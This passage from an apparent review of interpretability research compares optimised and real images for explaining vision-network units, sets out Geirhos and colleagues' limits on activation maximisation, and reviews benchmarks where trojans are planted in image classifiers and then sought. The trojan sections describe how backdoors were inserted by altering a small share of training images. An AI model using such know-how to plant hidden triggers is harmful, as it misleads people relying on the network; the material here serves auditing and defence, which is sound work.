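| Fourier method | 90% | 87% |

The results don't include a group shown real images or a group shown no references. Without the no-reference group, the high scores are hard to interpret. People shown images from the Fourier method scored 87% here for inner units but only about 67% in the 2021 study, so these questions were probably much easier. In Fel and colleagues' pilot, people scored 83% with no references. Much of VITAL's 95% might therefore come from the photographs and the position of the squares.

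The studies don't form a single ranking. Real images beat the Fourier method by 10 to 19 points when people chose between two photographs with a full set of references, but not when they chose between two copies of one photograph. MACO and VITAL beat the Fourier method on the second kind of task, so they might also beat real images there and still do much worse than real images on the first.

A study could compare real images with VITAL images by showing each kind to a separate group and asking both groups the same questions about the same units. The 2021 occlusion study also gave each participant only one kind of reference, so that other researchers could add new methods later without repeating the whole experiment.

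### Where optimised images might still help

A list of top-activating real images requires a dataset. If a hospital shares a trained network but can't share its patients' scans, an outside researcher may have no suitable images to run through it. Activation maximisation could still produce images to examine. The human tests don't rule out this use, because ImageNet was always available.

However, VITAL would not work here, because it also starts from real images. MACO needs only averages over natural images, which someone could calculate once and share. The Fourier method needs no images, but people shown images from related methods did little better than chance on Zimmermann and colleagues' harder questions.

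Optimised images might also help when real ones share a misleading background, such as the grass around the birds that activate a beak detector. An optimised image with a beak and no grass could show which one the detector responds to, or at least suggest what to test.

The occlusion study found no such benefit on average, but it used randomly chosen channels, many of which may not have had a misleading background. A more direct test would select units whose top-activating images share both an object and a background, then hide the object in one copy of a photograph and the background in the other. If optimised images have a special advantage, it should appear in this test.

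Such a test should also include real images with the irrelevant parts removed. In the 2021 study, blurring everything except the most activating patch worked about as well as an optimised image. This requires only forward passes with different parts of the photograph hidden or blurred, rather than a search for a new image.

Optimised and real images can also be shown together. Fel and colleagues recommend optimised images as a complement to other explanations, partly to guard against people seeing only what they expect. In the occlusion study, participants who saw both kinds did no better than the other groups. But they saw nine images in total, so each optimised image replaced a real one. The experiment didn't test whether adding optimised images to a full set of real ones would help.

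### Recent studies and reconstructions

The 2025 and 2026 studies discussed here do not repeat the comparison between optimised and real images. The VITAL studies do not use real images as a comparison. Colin and colleagues analysed answers from 377 people, but every participant saw a MACO image, nine real images and heat maps of where the feature was active together, so we can't tell from the results which of these helped.

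Other recent experiments use only real images. In *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026), participants saw 24 photographs from one end of a channel's range and chose which of two other groups of 24 matched them. Chiaburu and colleagues gave people five top-activating images for each of two sparse autoencoder features, one for leafless branches and one for bodies of water. The participants then predicted whether the activation would be low, medium or high in each of 16 parts of ten images.

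This test is more demanding than picking one of two photographs, because participants must judge where a feature is active and how strongly. It would be a good way to compare optimised and real references, but a slow one, since participants took 25 minutes on average for just the two features.

Reconstructions need a different kind of test because they are not about a single unit. In the human tests of inverted images described in earlier sections, people mostly had to recognise something, such as the object in an inverted HOG description or the category of a metamer. A person can do this well without being able to predict anything about the network.

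A forced-choice test could measure that ability too. Participants would study several photographs next to their reconstructions from one layer. They would then see a new photograph and two altered copies, one with a different colour and one with an object moved, and choose the alteration that changes the layer's activations more. If the reconstructions keep positions but lose colours, participants who notice this should choose the moved object. A second group could see the photographs without reconstructions, and a third could see the results of probes for colour and position. The difference between the second and third groups would show how much the probes help, and the first group's score would show whether the reconstructions help more.

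## Whether an extreme image describes ordinary behaviour

Most of the photographs in the human tests came from the ends of a unit's activation range, and people's accuracy fell sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues chose less extreme ones. Optimised images can be even more extreme, because the search can push a unit's activation well beyond what any photograph produces. Whether such an image helps explain the unit's response to ordinary photographs depends on how the network reaches the high activation and on what the unit does over the rest of its range.

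### Comparing an optimised image with real cats

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) argued in *Don't trust your eyes* that if an optimised image for "cat" explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They tested this on Inception V1, using optimised images made by the Fourier method. They chose class units because it is clear what those are meant to respond to.

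1. Choose ten classes at random and make ten optimised images for each.
2. Run them through the network along with photographs, leaving out any photograph that the network labels wrongly.
3. At each layer, calculate the Spearman correlation between the activations of two images. This ranks each image's activations from lowest to highest and measures how well the rankings agree, with 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones.
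4. Average the correlations for pairs of photographs from the same class (s_same), pairs of photographs from different classes (s_diff), and pairs made up of an optimised image and a photograph of its class (s_opt).
5. Rescale the result to (s_opt − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff).

A score of 1 means that an optimised cat resembles a real cat as much as two real cats resemble each other. A score of 0 means that it resembles a real cat no more than an airplane does. For example, if the three averages at some layer were 0.30, 0.20 and 0.22, the score would be 0.2. (Comparing every pair of photographs at all 138 layers and sub-layers would have taken about 1,800 years, so Geirhos and colleagues used a sample.)

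The score stayed near 0 for about the first two thirds of Inception V1 and rose only in the last third. Cosine similarity and ordinary correlation showed the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these optimised images do not explain how the network processes natural images.

The low scores in the earliest layers are not very informative. Those layers respond to edges and colours, so two images of cats are hardly more alike there than images of a cat and an airplane, and the score is calculated by dividing by that small difference. Geirhos and colleagues accept that an optimised image may differ from photographs in such low-level features. Their argument depends on the middle layers, which *Feature Visualization* described as responding to parts of objects. An optimised image of a cat should therefore resemble photographs of cats in those layers, but it mostly doesn't.

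Perhaps any unusual picture would score low. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the baselines with photographs from two other collections. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is harder for most classifiers, and NINCO contains only objects from outside those classes. In both, photographs of the same class were still much more alike than optimised images and ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of dataset therefore can't explain the result, although optimised images may be a far more drastic change. Line drawings would be a harder comparison, because if a drawing that the network correctly labels "cat" also scored near 0, low scores would not be specific to optimised images.

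The check also measures how similar the activations are, but similar activations do not necessarily mean that the network computes the cat score in the same way. The check counts every unit in a layer equally, including those that respond to the sofa behind the cat and have no effect on the cat score. A more direct test would be to switch off the earlier channels that contribute most to the cat score on photographs and see whether the score for the optimised image also falls.

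### Images that stay closer to photographs

*Feature Accentuation* is a method that does much better on this check. Instead of starting from noise, *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a photograph x and searches for the image x′ that maximises

fᵢ(x′) − λ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖,

where f(x) is the set of activations at an early layer. The penalty keeps the network's early response close to its response to the photograph while the search exaggerates whatever activates unit i. With a moderate λ, the resulting images correlated with photographs of the class even more than those photographs correlated with one another. With λ at zero, the images drifted towards ordinary optimised images and the similarity fell.

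An image that exaggerates what cats have in common can score higher than a real cat photograph without being more natural. Suppose the activations for every cat photograph consist of a shared cat pattern plus unrelated variation of the same size. Two photographs then have a correlation of 0.5, while the shared pattern alone has a correlation of about 0.71 with each of them.

An image that takes a natural route through the network can still be a poor explanation. When the search raised the "school bus" score of an iguana photograph, it added bus-like details, although "school bus" was among the classes the photograph had suppressed most. A viewer might wrongly conclude that the network had seen something bus-like in the iguana. *Feature Accentuation* therefore adds a mask that hides areas where the feature was not active in the original photograph.

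The method was also tested on people, using photographs that strongly activate a unit but don't resemble its top-activating images. People chose which of two similar photographs activated the unit more. They were right 58.4% of the time with accentuated images, 55.9% with top-activating real images and 50.3% with no explanation. The reported advantage is statistically significant (p = 0.021), but the standard errors are about 5 points each, so the gap between accentuated and real images is hard to rely on.

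Görgün and colleagues do not report this check for VITAL, which matches the activations of real images. Their closest evidence is a map of activations from ResNet50's second-to-last layer for five dog breeds. VITAL's images fall in the middle of the cluster for the right breed, while the Fourier method's images all fall on a single point away from the photographs. But the map covers only one late layer, and in Inception V1 even the Fourier images scored better in late layers. DeepInversion's images also fell in the right clusters, even though people could hardly recognise a dog in them.

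VITAL would probably do well on the full check, but it might not, because it ignores position when matching activations and the check compares them one position at a time. A pass would be weaker evidence for VITAL than for a method that only maximises a unit, because VITAL optimises for resemblance to real activations.

Passing the check is necessary but not sufficient. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a dataset where every cow stands on grass. A realistic optimised image of a cow on grass would pass, but a viewer would still mistake the unit for a cow detector.

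### What the extremes leave open

Even a perfect optimised image shows only where a unit's activation is highest. Take a unit whose input is a single number x between 0 and 1, and compare two possible rules for its activation:

f(x) = x²⁰ and g(x) = 1 − (1 − x)²⁰.

Suppose two units respond to an input x between 0 and 1, one with activation f(x) = x^20 and the other with g(x) = 1 − (1 − x)^20. Both activations rise steadily from 0 to 1, so activation maximisation returns x = 1 for each unit, and a search for the least activating input returns x = 0. But at x = 0.5, f is about 0.000001 and g is about 0.999999. The first unit reaches half its maximum only at x = 0.966, while the second reaches it at x = 0.034. The extreme inputs therefore can't distinguish a unit that is almost inactive over most of the range from one that is almost fully active over most of it.

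Someone who knows only the extremes has to make the same prediction for both units at 0.5, and any prediction will be wrong by at least 0.499999 for one of them.

Geirhos and colleagues turn this reasoning into theorems. They let f be any function from images, with pixel values between 0 and 1, to activations between 0 and 1. An ideal search returns

Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max),

the least and most activating images and their activations. D is any rule for turning these four things into a prediction for every other image. It could stand for a person or another network.

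One rule is always available, which is to guess halfway between f_min and f_max. Its error is never more than (f_max − f_min)/2. By their first theorem, no rule can guarantee anything better. For every D and every f in certain classes of function, the same class contains an f′ with Φ(f′) = Φ(f) and

max over x of |f′(x) − D(Φ(f′))(x)| ≥ (f_max − f_min)/2.

The second theorem concerns an easier question, whether an image's activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum. Let m be the midpoint, (f_min + f_max)/2. For every D and every f that isn't constant, there is again an f′ in the same class with the same extremes, and an image x for which D gives the wrong side of m:

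max over x of |1[f′(x) > m] − 1[D(Φ(f′))(x) > m]| = 1,

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

With some further theorems for special cases, the results are:

| What is known about the unit's function | Can the extremes guarantee an exact prediction? | A close approximation? | Whether an activation is nearer the maximum or minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | No |
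| It is a neural network | No | No | No |
| It is a network trained to minimise average error | No | No | No |
| Its activation changes at no more than a known rate L | No | No | Only if L is small |
| It is made of flat or evenly sloping pieces | No | No | No |
| It only rises, or only falls, as pixel values increase | No | No | No |
| It is convex (it never rises above a straight line between two of its points) | No | No | No |
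| It is a weighted sum of several pixels plus a constant | No | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one pixel plus a constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Assuming a limit L on how fast the activation can change narrows its possible values between the extremes. Suppose the minimum is 0 at x = 0 and the maximum is 1 at x = 1. If L is 1.2, the activation at 0.8 can be at most 0.24 below the maximum, so it must be at least 0.76. But a function such as x²⁰, which has the same extremes, has a slope of 20 at its maximum, and with L = 20 the activation at 0.8 could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Adversarial training tends to make activations change more slowly, but it does not guarantee a limit close to 1.2. The slower change fits the finding that people make better predictions from a robust network's optimised images.

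It is surprising that even a weighted sum of several pixels gets a "no". When each pixel must lie between 0 and 1, the most activating image sets every pixel with a positive weight to 1 and every pixel with a negative weight to 0. The image shows the signs of the weights but not their sizes. With two pixels, for instance,

0.99x₁ − 0.01x₂ + 0.01 and 0.01x₁ − 0.99x₂ + 0.99

both have their maximum of 1 at (1, 0) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 1). For an all-white image, (1, 1), the first gives 0.99 and the second 0.01.

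This negative answer depends on how the search limits the image. If the search fixes the image's overall length instead, as Erhan and colleagues did, the best image is the unit's filter, which does show the relative sizes of the weights. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularisation could help with such simple functions in a similar way.

### From the worst case to trained networks

The theorems rule out certain guarantees, but the errors they describe may be rare. A rule D fails if it is badly wrong about a single image for a single function in the class. The image could be pure static, and the function could be one that training almost never produces. A person could predict a unit correctly on 999 photographs out of 1,000 without having such a guarantee.

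Geirhos and colleagues point out that these results also apply to top-activating real images, since two simple functions can share their five or ten highest points and differ nearby. Such images would pass the check on earlier layers because they are photographs, but they too come from the top of the activation range. A random sample of photographs can't determine a function everywhere either, but it supports statistical estimates about other photographs from the same source. In the example above, one measurement at a random x would distinguish f from g about 93% of the time.

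People score above chance with optimised images, which shows that trained units are often more regular than the worst case. Geirhos and colleagues consider this compatible with their counterexamples, because a person's way of reading the images may happen to suit the tested units. The same person would do worse than chance on other functions with the same extremes. This is true of the whole class of functions, but it matters in practice only if training produces many of those other functions. Geirhos and colleagues say that their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn, but leave open how often networks learn them.

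The human tests don't settle that question either, because optimised images hardly helped people with the less extreme photographs. So the evidence for regularity is strongest near the extremes.

Geirhos and colleagues report what they call preliminary evidence that simpler units may be easier to interpret. For 84 units of Inception V1, they ran activation maximisation starting from top-activating photographs and measured how much the direction of the search changed from one step to the next. For a perfectly linear unit, the direction would not change. Less change in direction over the first few steps was associated with better human predictions (a rank correlation of −0.36, p = 0.001). But the correlation was weaker over the full 512 steps, and how far the search strayed from a straight line showed no relationship with the predictions.

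More direct evidence about the middle of the range comes from Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*. They set each channel of a ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded how much this changed the network's accuracy and error on each ImageNet validation image. They then ranked the images by how strongly they activated the channel, and added up how much of the total change came from the top of the list:

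| Most activating images included | Share of the effect, first convolutional layer | Share of the effect, last group of layers | Share of the effect, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

The top 0.2% is 100 images, far more than anyone usually looks at. Across all layers, each accounts for about seven times as much of a channel's effect as an average image, but together they account for very little of it. Some of the remaining effect may be of little interest, because the calculation adds up the size of every change, and thousands of tiny changes in error on unrelated photographs could make a large total. Even so, it would be hard to argue from these figures that a channel has most of its effect at the top of the range.

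A channel can also respond to different things at different activation levels. Oikarinen and Weng found one that responds to different types of bird at different levels, so someone who saw only its top images would still describe it roughly correctly. Another, channel 136 in the last group of layers, responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. They therefore describe a channel by a weighted list of concepts fitted to all its activations. One such list begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled.

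### Exploring and confirming

Geirhos and colleagues recommend optimised images for exploratory but not confirmatory work. In exploratory work, a researcher who sees that an optimised image for unit 150, the airplane unit described earlier, is full of wings might guess that wings activate it, then test the idea by measuring the unit's activation on photographs of birds, airplanes with hidden wings and wingless rockets. In confirmatory work, the researcher already believes that the unit detects wings, generates an image, sees wings and counts this as proof.

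The image is weak evidence for the researcher's account of the unit because the unit could behave in many other ways and still produce it. Between 0 and 1, its response could resemble x²⁰, staying near zero until a picture is crammed with wings, or 1 − (1 − x)²⁰, coming close to its maximum for almost anything with a straight edge. It could also respond to dogs at half strength. Measuring its responses to ordinary photographs can distinguish these possibilities and can show that the researcher's account is wrong.

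Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its optimised images mislead while its behaviour on ordinary photographs barely changes. They advise anyone proposing a new method to run the check on earlier layers, and anyone using optimised images to combine them with other evidence, including real images.

The nine real images that activate a unit most share the main weakness of the optimised image, because they also show only extreme activations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) instead pairs optimised images with real ones drawn at random from ten equal intervals between zero and the unit's highest observed activation. For channel 136, nine photographs of skiers would match an optimised image of a ski slope, but a few photographs from the middle intervals would probably include a dog.

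## Using generated images to find faults in a network

The practical test of exploring a network with generated images is whether they lead people to faults they would otherwise have missed. This is hard to judge with an ordinary network because nobody has a complete list of its faults. If a search finds nothing, the tool may be poor or the network may be sound. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* by planting the faults themselves.

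### Twelve planted faults

They gave a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet 12 *trojans*. A trojan is a hidden rule that makes a network give a particular wrong label when a particular trigger appears. One of them makes the network label photographs containing a fork as "cicada". To plant the trojans, Casper and colleagues altered or relabelled a small share of the training images and trained the network on them for two more passes through the data. There were four trojans of each kind:

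| Kind of trigger | Example | Share of training images changed, per trojan | How often the trigger works |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small picture pasted into the photograph | Smiley emoji | 1 in 3,000 | 92–98% |
| A change in the style of the whole photograph | Elephant skin | 1 in 3,000 | 82–100% |
| An object already in the photograph | Fork | About 1 in 1,500 | 31–43% |

They then compared nine ways of generating images that might reveal the triggers. Four were versions of activation maximisation, aimed either at the output for the wrong label or at ten inner units that contribute to it. Another, TABOR, comes from security research on hidden triggers. The other four use patches, small pictures that change the label of any photograph they are pasted into. One optimises the patch directly, and two make it with an image generator. The last, SNAFUE, starts with generated patches and searches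 for real pictures that produce similar activations.

For each trojan, participants saw the ten best images from one method and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Each method had its own group of 100 people, and a tenth group saw the images from all nine.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that people scored 49% on average with the best single method. SNAFUE, one version of activation maximisation and the two generator methods did best. The Fourier method, which made most of the optimised images in the human tests described earlier, showed no convincing sign of success. Images of inner units helped less than images of the output, probably because several units together recognise a trigger and each of them also responds to other things. No method revealed the style triggers.

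Casper and colleagues also tested 16 attribution tools, which highlight the parts of a photograph that mattered for its label. They used photographs that contained a pasted trigger, and measured how well the highlighted area matched the trigger's position. Most of the tools struggled to beat a simple edge detector. Only occlusion, Zeiler and Fergus's method of covering parts of the photograph, did so consistently. Because image generation doesn't need photographs containing the trigger, Casper and colleagues conclude that it does "more with less". However, the two tests used different measures, so their scores can't show which kind of tool is better.

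The benchmark also made the task easier than a real audit. The researchers knew which wrong label to investigate, and participants had a list that included the right answer. Casper and colleagues add that planted faults tend to be unusually strong associations, so ordinary faults may be much harder to find.

They argue that searching a dataset can't reveal a trigger that the dataset doesn't contain. This applies to the emoji and the elephant skin, but forks already appear in ImageNet. If forks are as common in its 50,000 validation photographs as in the training data, about 33 of them would show one, and the network would label about ten of those "cicada". The validation set has only 50 real cicadas, so someone looking through everything labelled "cicada" would probably notice the forks. The benchmark did not include this simple search as a comparison.

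### Four secret triggers

The network also had four secret trojans, all triggered by ordinary objects. A competition that ended in March 2024 invited researchers to identify them by any means, and to beat the 49% record on the original 12. Five entries guessed the secret triggers:

| Entry | Spoon (gives "lawn mower") | Carrot (gives "drum") | Chair (gives "coho salmon") | Potted plant (gives "punching bag") |
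|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |

TextCAVs found all four without generating an image. It uses CLIP to turn a word such as "carrot" into a direction in the network's activations, then uses gradients to estimate how much that direction raises the score for "drum". Comparing these estimates with those from a clean network shows which words raise the score only in the faulty one. But the method needs a list of candidate words, which came from a language model.

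RFLA-Gen2, which generates patches, also found all four and set a new record with crowdworkers on the original 12. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* ranks TextCAVs third of four entries in that part of the competition, behind RFLA-Gen2 and FEUD. So pictures had some advantage with crowdworkers. But RFLA-Gen2 also used a clean network for comparison, which an auditor may not have.

The competition also showed why plain activation maximisation tends to miss faults. Suppose a network's score for "cicada" is 10 times the amount of cicada in an image plus 4 times the amount of fork, and the response to forks is the fault. Among images of length 1, the highest-scoring one has 0.93 of cicada and only 0.37 of fork, so the cicada dominates the picture. If the search must avoid anything that looks like a cicada, it returns the fork alone. RFLA-Gen2 and FEUD both penalise resemblance to the label's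 normal appearance. Prototype Generation, which is closer to ordinary activation maximisation, had to change its objective because the normal features were hiding the trojans.

A person or a model also has to interpret the generated images. FEUD uses other models to caption its images and make them more realistic. In Carnegie Mellon University's *SaTML CNN Interpretability Competition Submission* (2024), its captions correctly mention a fork and donuts, but its caption for the apple trigger is "someone holding a blue and green object in their hands".

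### Noodles and woks

The activation atlas, described earlier, revealed faults that nobody had planted. To compare two classes, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* arranges the averaged optimised images by how much more they support one class than the other. For "frying pan" and "wok", most of the differences were expected, such as the wok's deeper, rounder shape. But the wok side also included an image that looked like noodles.

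The generated image suggested that the network was partly relying on noodles to identify the pan. It could not establish this, because it might have activated the network through some detail that real noodles lack. Carter and colleagues therefore pasted a picture of noodles into a photograph of a frying pan. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* reports that noodles in the corner are enough to make the network change its label. However, the noodles lowered the score for the original class less than the patches in the other examples did.

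Carter and colleagues suspect that the network learned the association because its training data contained more woks with noodles than frying pans with noodles, but they don't report a count. Counting these images would test that explanation. A list of mislabelled frying pans might have revealed the problem without an atlas.

That would not work for the baseball that makes a network classify a grey whale as a great white shark. Photographs of whales with baseballs hardly exist, so a researcher has to create the combination. One could paste every available picture into photographs of whales, but with the 265,457 candidate pictures and 50 photographs that Casper and colleagues used for SNAFUE, this would take more than 13 million forward passes for one pair of classes.

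SNAFUE makes the search take much less computation. It uses about 20,000 forward and backward passes to generate ten patches, picks the 300 real pictures whose activations are most similar, and tests those with about 15,000 more passes. It also has to run every candidate picture through the network, but only once for all pairs of classes. On a ResNet-18, this method found working patches for all nine published examples of such attacks on ImageNet networks, including three from the atlas. In most cases they resembled the patches people had found by hand. It also found new faults. For example, a picture of a cat made the network label an envelope as a carton.

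These results are among the best evidence that generating images helps to find faults, but they don't show that people learn much by looking at those images. The generated patches guide the search, and a person only needs to see the real pictures at the end.

### Testing reconstructions on faulty networks

There is very little evidence on whether reconstructions reveal faults. The closest test is by Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, who used *caricatures*. A caricature of a photograph x is the image x′ that maximises

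f(x′) · f(x),

the sum of the products of their activations at one layer. Like a reconstruction, it starts from one photograph's activations. But it exaggerates them instead of matching them, so it is only a relative of feature inversion.

Denain and Steinhardt trained or collected 24 abnormal versions of ResNet-50, along with 12 normal ones that differed only in their random starting weights. They made caricatures of the same 50 photographs with each network. They used an image-comparison network to measure how much each abnormal network's caricatures differed from the normal ones, relative to the usual difference between normal networks. A method counted as detecting a fault if the abnormal network's average score was higher than that of every normal network.

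Caricatures detected all six networks with a hidden trigger, but only one of the four trained on photographs with the class number printed in the corner, and none of the three trained without any examples of one class. Integrated gradients, an attribution method, detected all four networks trained on the numbered photographs but only one of the six with triggers.

Finding the cause was harder. In a second test, Denain and Steinhardt checked whether the scores were higher for photographs that set off the fault. On this test, 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. For the hidden triggers, attribution methods scored 94% to 100%, while most layers' caricatures were much closer to chance. Only caricatures from the deepest layer tested did fairly well, scoring 69% to 93%.

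In this experiment, no person looked for faults, and the researchers knew about all of them beforehand. Half of the networks with triggers had also learned them from 30% to 50% of the training data, which should make them easy to detect. But the result suggests that inverse images could help people compare networks. Two networks trained from different random weights may use their units differently, so comparing their activations one by one is not meaningful. Caricatures turn both sets of activations into pictures, which are easy to compare. Forward measures of similarity between representations can also do this job, and the study did not test whether caricatures do it better.

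### Diffusion models and known biases

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) uses images from a diffusion model to describe a classifier's biases in words. It adjusts a text prompt until the resulting images strongly activate a chosen class. Other models then caption the images and summarise what the captions have in common. Optimising the prompt takes about ten minutes per class.

They tested it on two standard datasets with known biases. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. In CelebA, few of the blond people are men. DEXTER produced words for each class, which Carnemolla and colleagues used to find the neglected groups in the data and retrain the classifier. The main result is the accuracy on the group that each classifier handles worst:

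| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.7% | 62.6% |
| DEXTER, words from generated images | 91.3% | 90.5% |
| B2T, words from captions of misclassified real images | 90.4% | 90.7% |
| LADDER, hypotheses from real images | 89.2% | 92.4% |

Generated images worked about as well as real ones, so finding these biases did not require generated images. DEXTER's advantage is that it can produce its words without any data, although finding the neglected groups and retraining still required the dataset.

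In another experiment, DEXTER wrote reports on classifiers that estimate age, some of them trained on data with an unequal mix of men and women. People who already knew about the biases rated the reports about 4 out of 5. Their ratings show that the reports seemed accurate and clear, but don't show whether the reports would help someone discover a bias.

Other recent methods find similar faults without generating images. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) looks for features that strongly influence a class but rarely occur with it in the data. It gives examples for "freight car" and "hummingbird", though the association between freight cars and graffiti was already known. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* located known associations of this kind inside a network and switched off the features responsible. The network then relied less on those associations,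 with little loss of overall accuracy.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted a red patch in the training data of a network that distinguishes sheep from cows. The network mistook a sheep for a cow in a photograph without the patch, so a heat map of that photograph could not reveal the cause. Tracing the mistake to the most influential training image revealed it. The fault was known beforehand, but the method found it in real images.

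### Medical images

Medical classifiers have well-known faults of this kind. In photographs of skin, for example, band-aids appear mostly next to harmless lesions, so a network can learn to treat a band-aid as a sign that a lesion is benign.

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, look for such shortcuts in real images. Their software picks out unusual images or features for people to inspect. If these show band-aids, the researchers find a direction h in the network's activations that represents band-aids and give every image the score

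h · f(x).

People check the highest-scoring images, correct any wrong labels and recalculate the direction. The method found both planted and naturally occurring faults in several kinds of medical data, including skin photographs and chest X-rays. Some of these faults, like the band-aids, were already well known. The score is a forward measurement, so it doesn't require generating an image.

Most generative work in medicine uses *counterfactual images*, which are versions of a real scan edited to change the classifier's answer. If an edit that changes the answer from "benign" to "melanoma" also removes a band-aid, the classifier may be using the band-aid as a shortcut. To reveal signals that experts don't yet know about, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, trained an image generator to show the visual attributes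 that matter to a classifier, then used these to form hypotheses. An unfamiliar attribute could be a medical discovery or a fault in the data. *Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)*, a review, notes that the method can't establish causes and that social biases in the data complicate the results.

Editing images can also test a suspected fault. *RoentMod* (2025) modifies chest X-rays to identify and correct shortcuts in the networks that interpret them. Real X-rays with and without a suspected shortcut usually come from different patients and may differ in many other ways. An edited pair can keep the patient the same, which is an advantage over existing scans as long as the editor changes nothing else. With text-guided editors, though, someone has to suspect the shortcut first.

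*Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty* (2025) avoids the problem of a separate generator by using the diffusion model as the classifier. The model reconstructs the image under each possible diagnosis and chooses the diagnosis with the smallest error. The paper argues that its counterfactuals let people identify shortcuts, but its examples show changes in ordinary signs of disease, such as a skin lesion changing colour or fluid around the lungs decreasing.

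Realistic images do not necessarily help find faults. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, eye specialists could hardly distinguish counterfactual retinal images from real ones and found clinically meaningful information in them. A generator trained on retinal scans might produce such images even if the classifier relied on something irrelevant. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) leaves to future work whether clinicians can use counterfactuals to audit a classifier.
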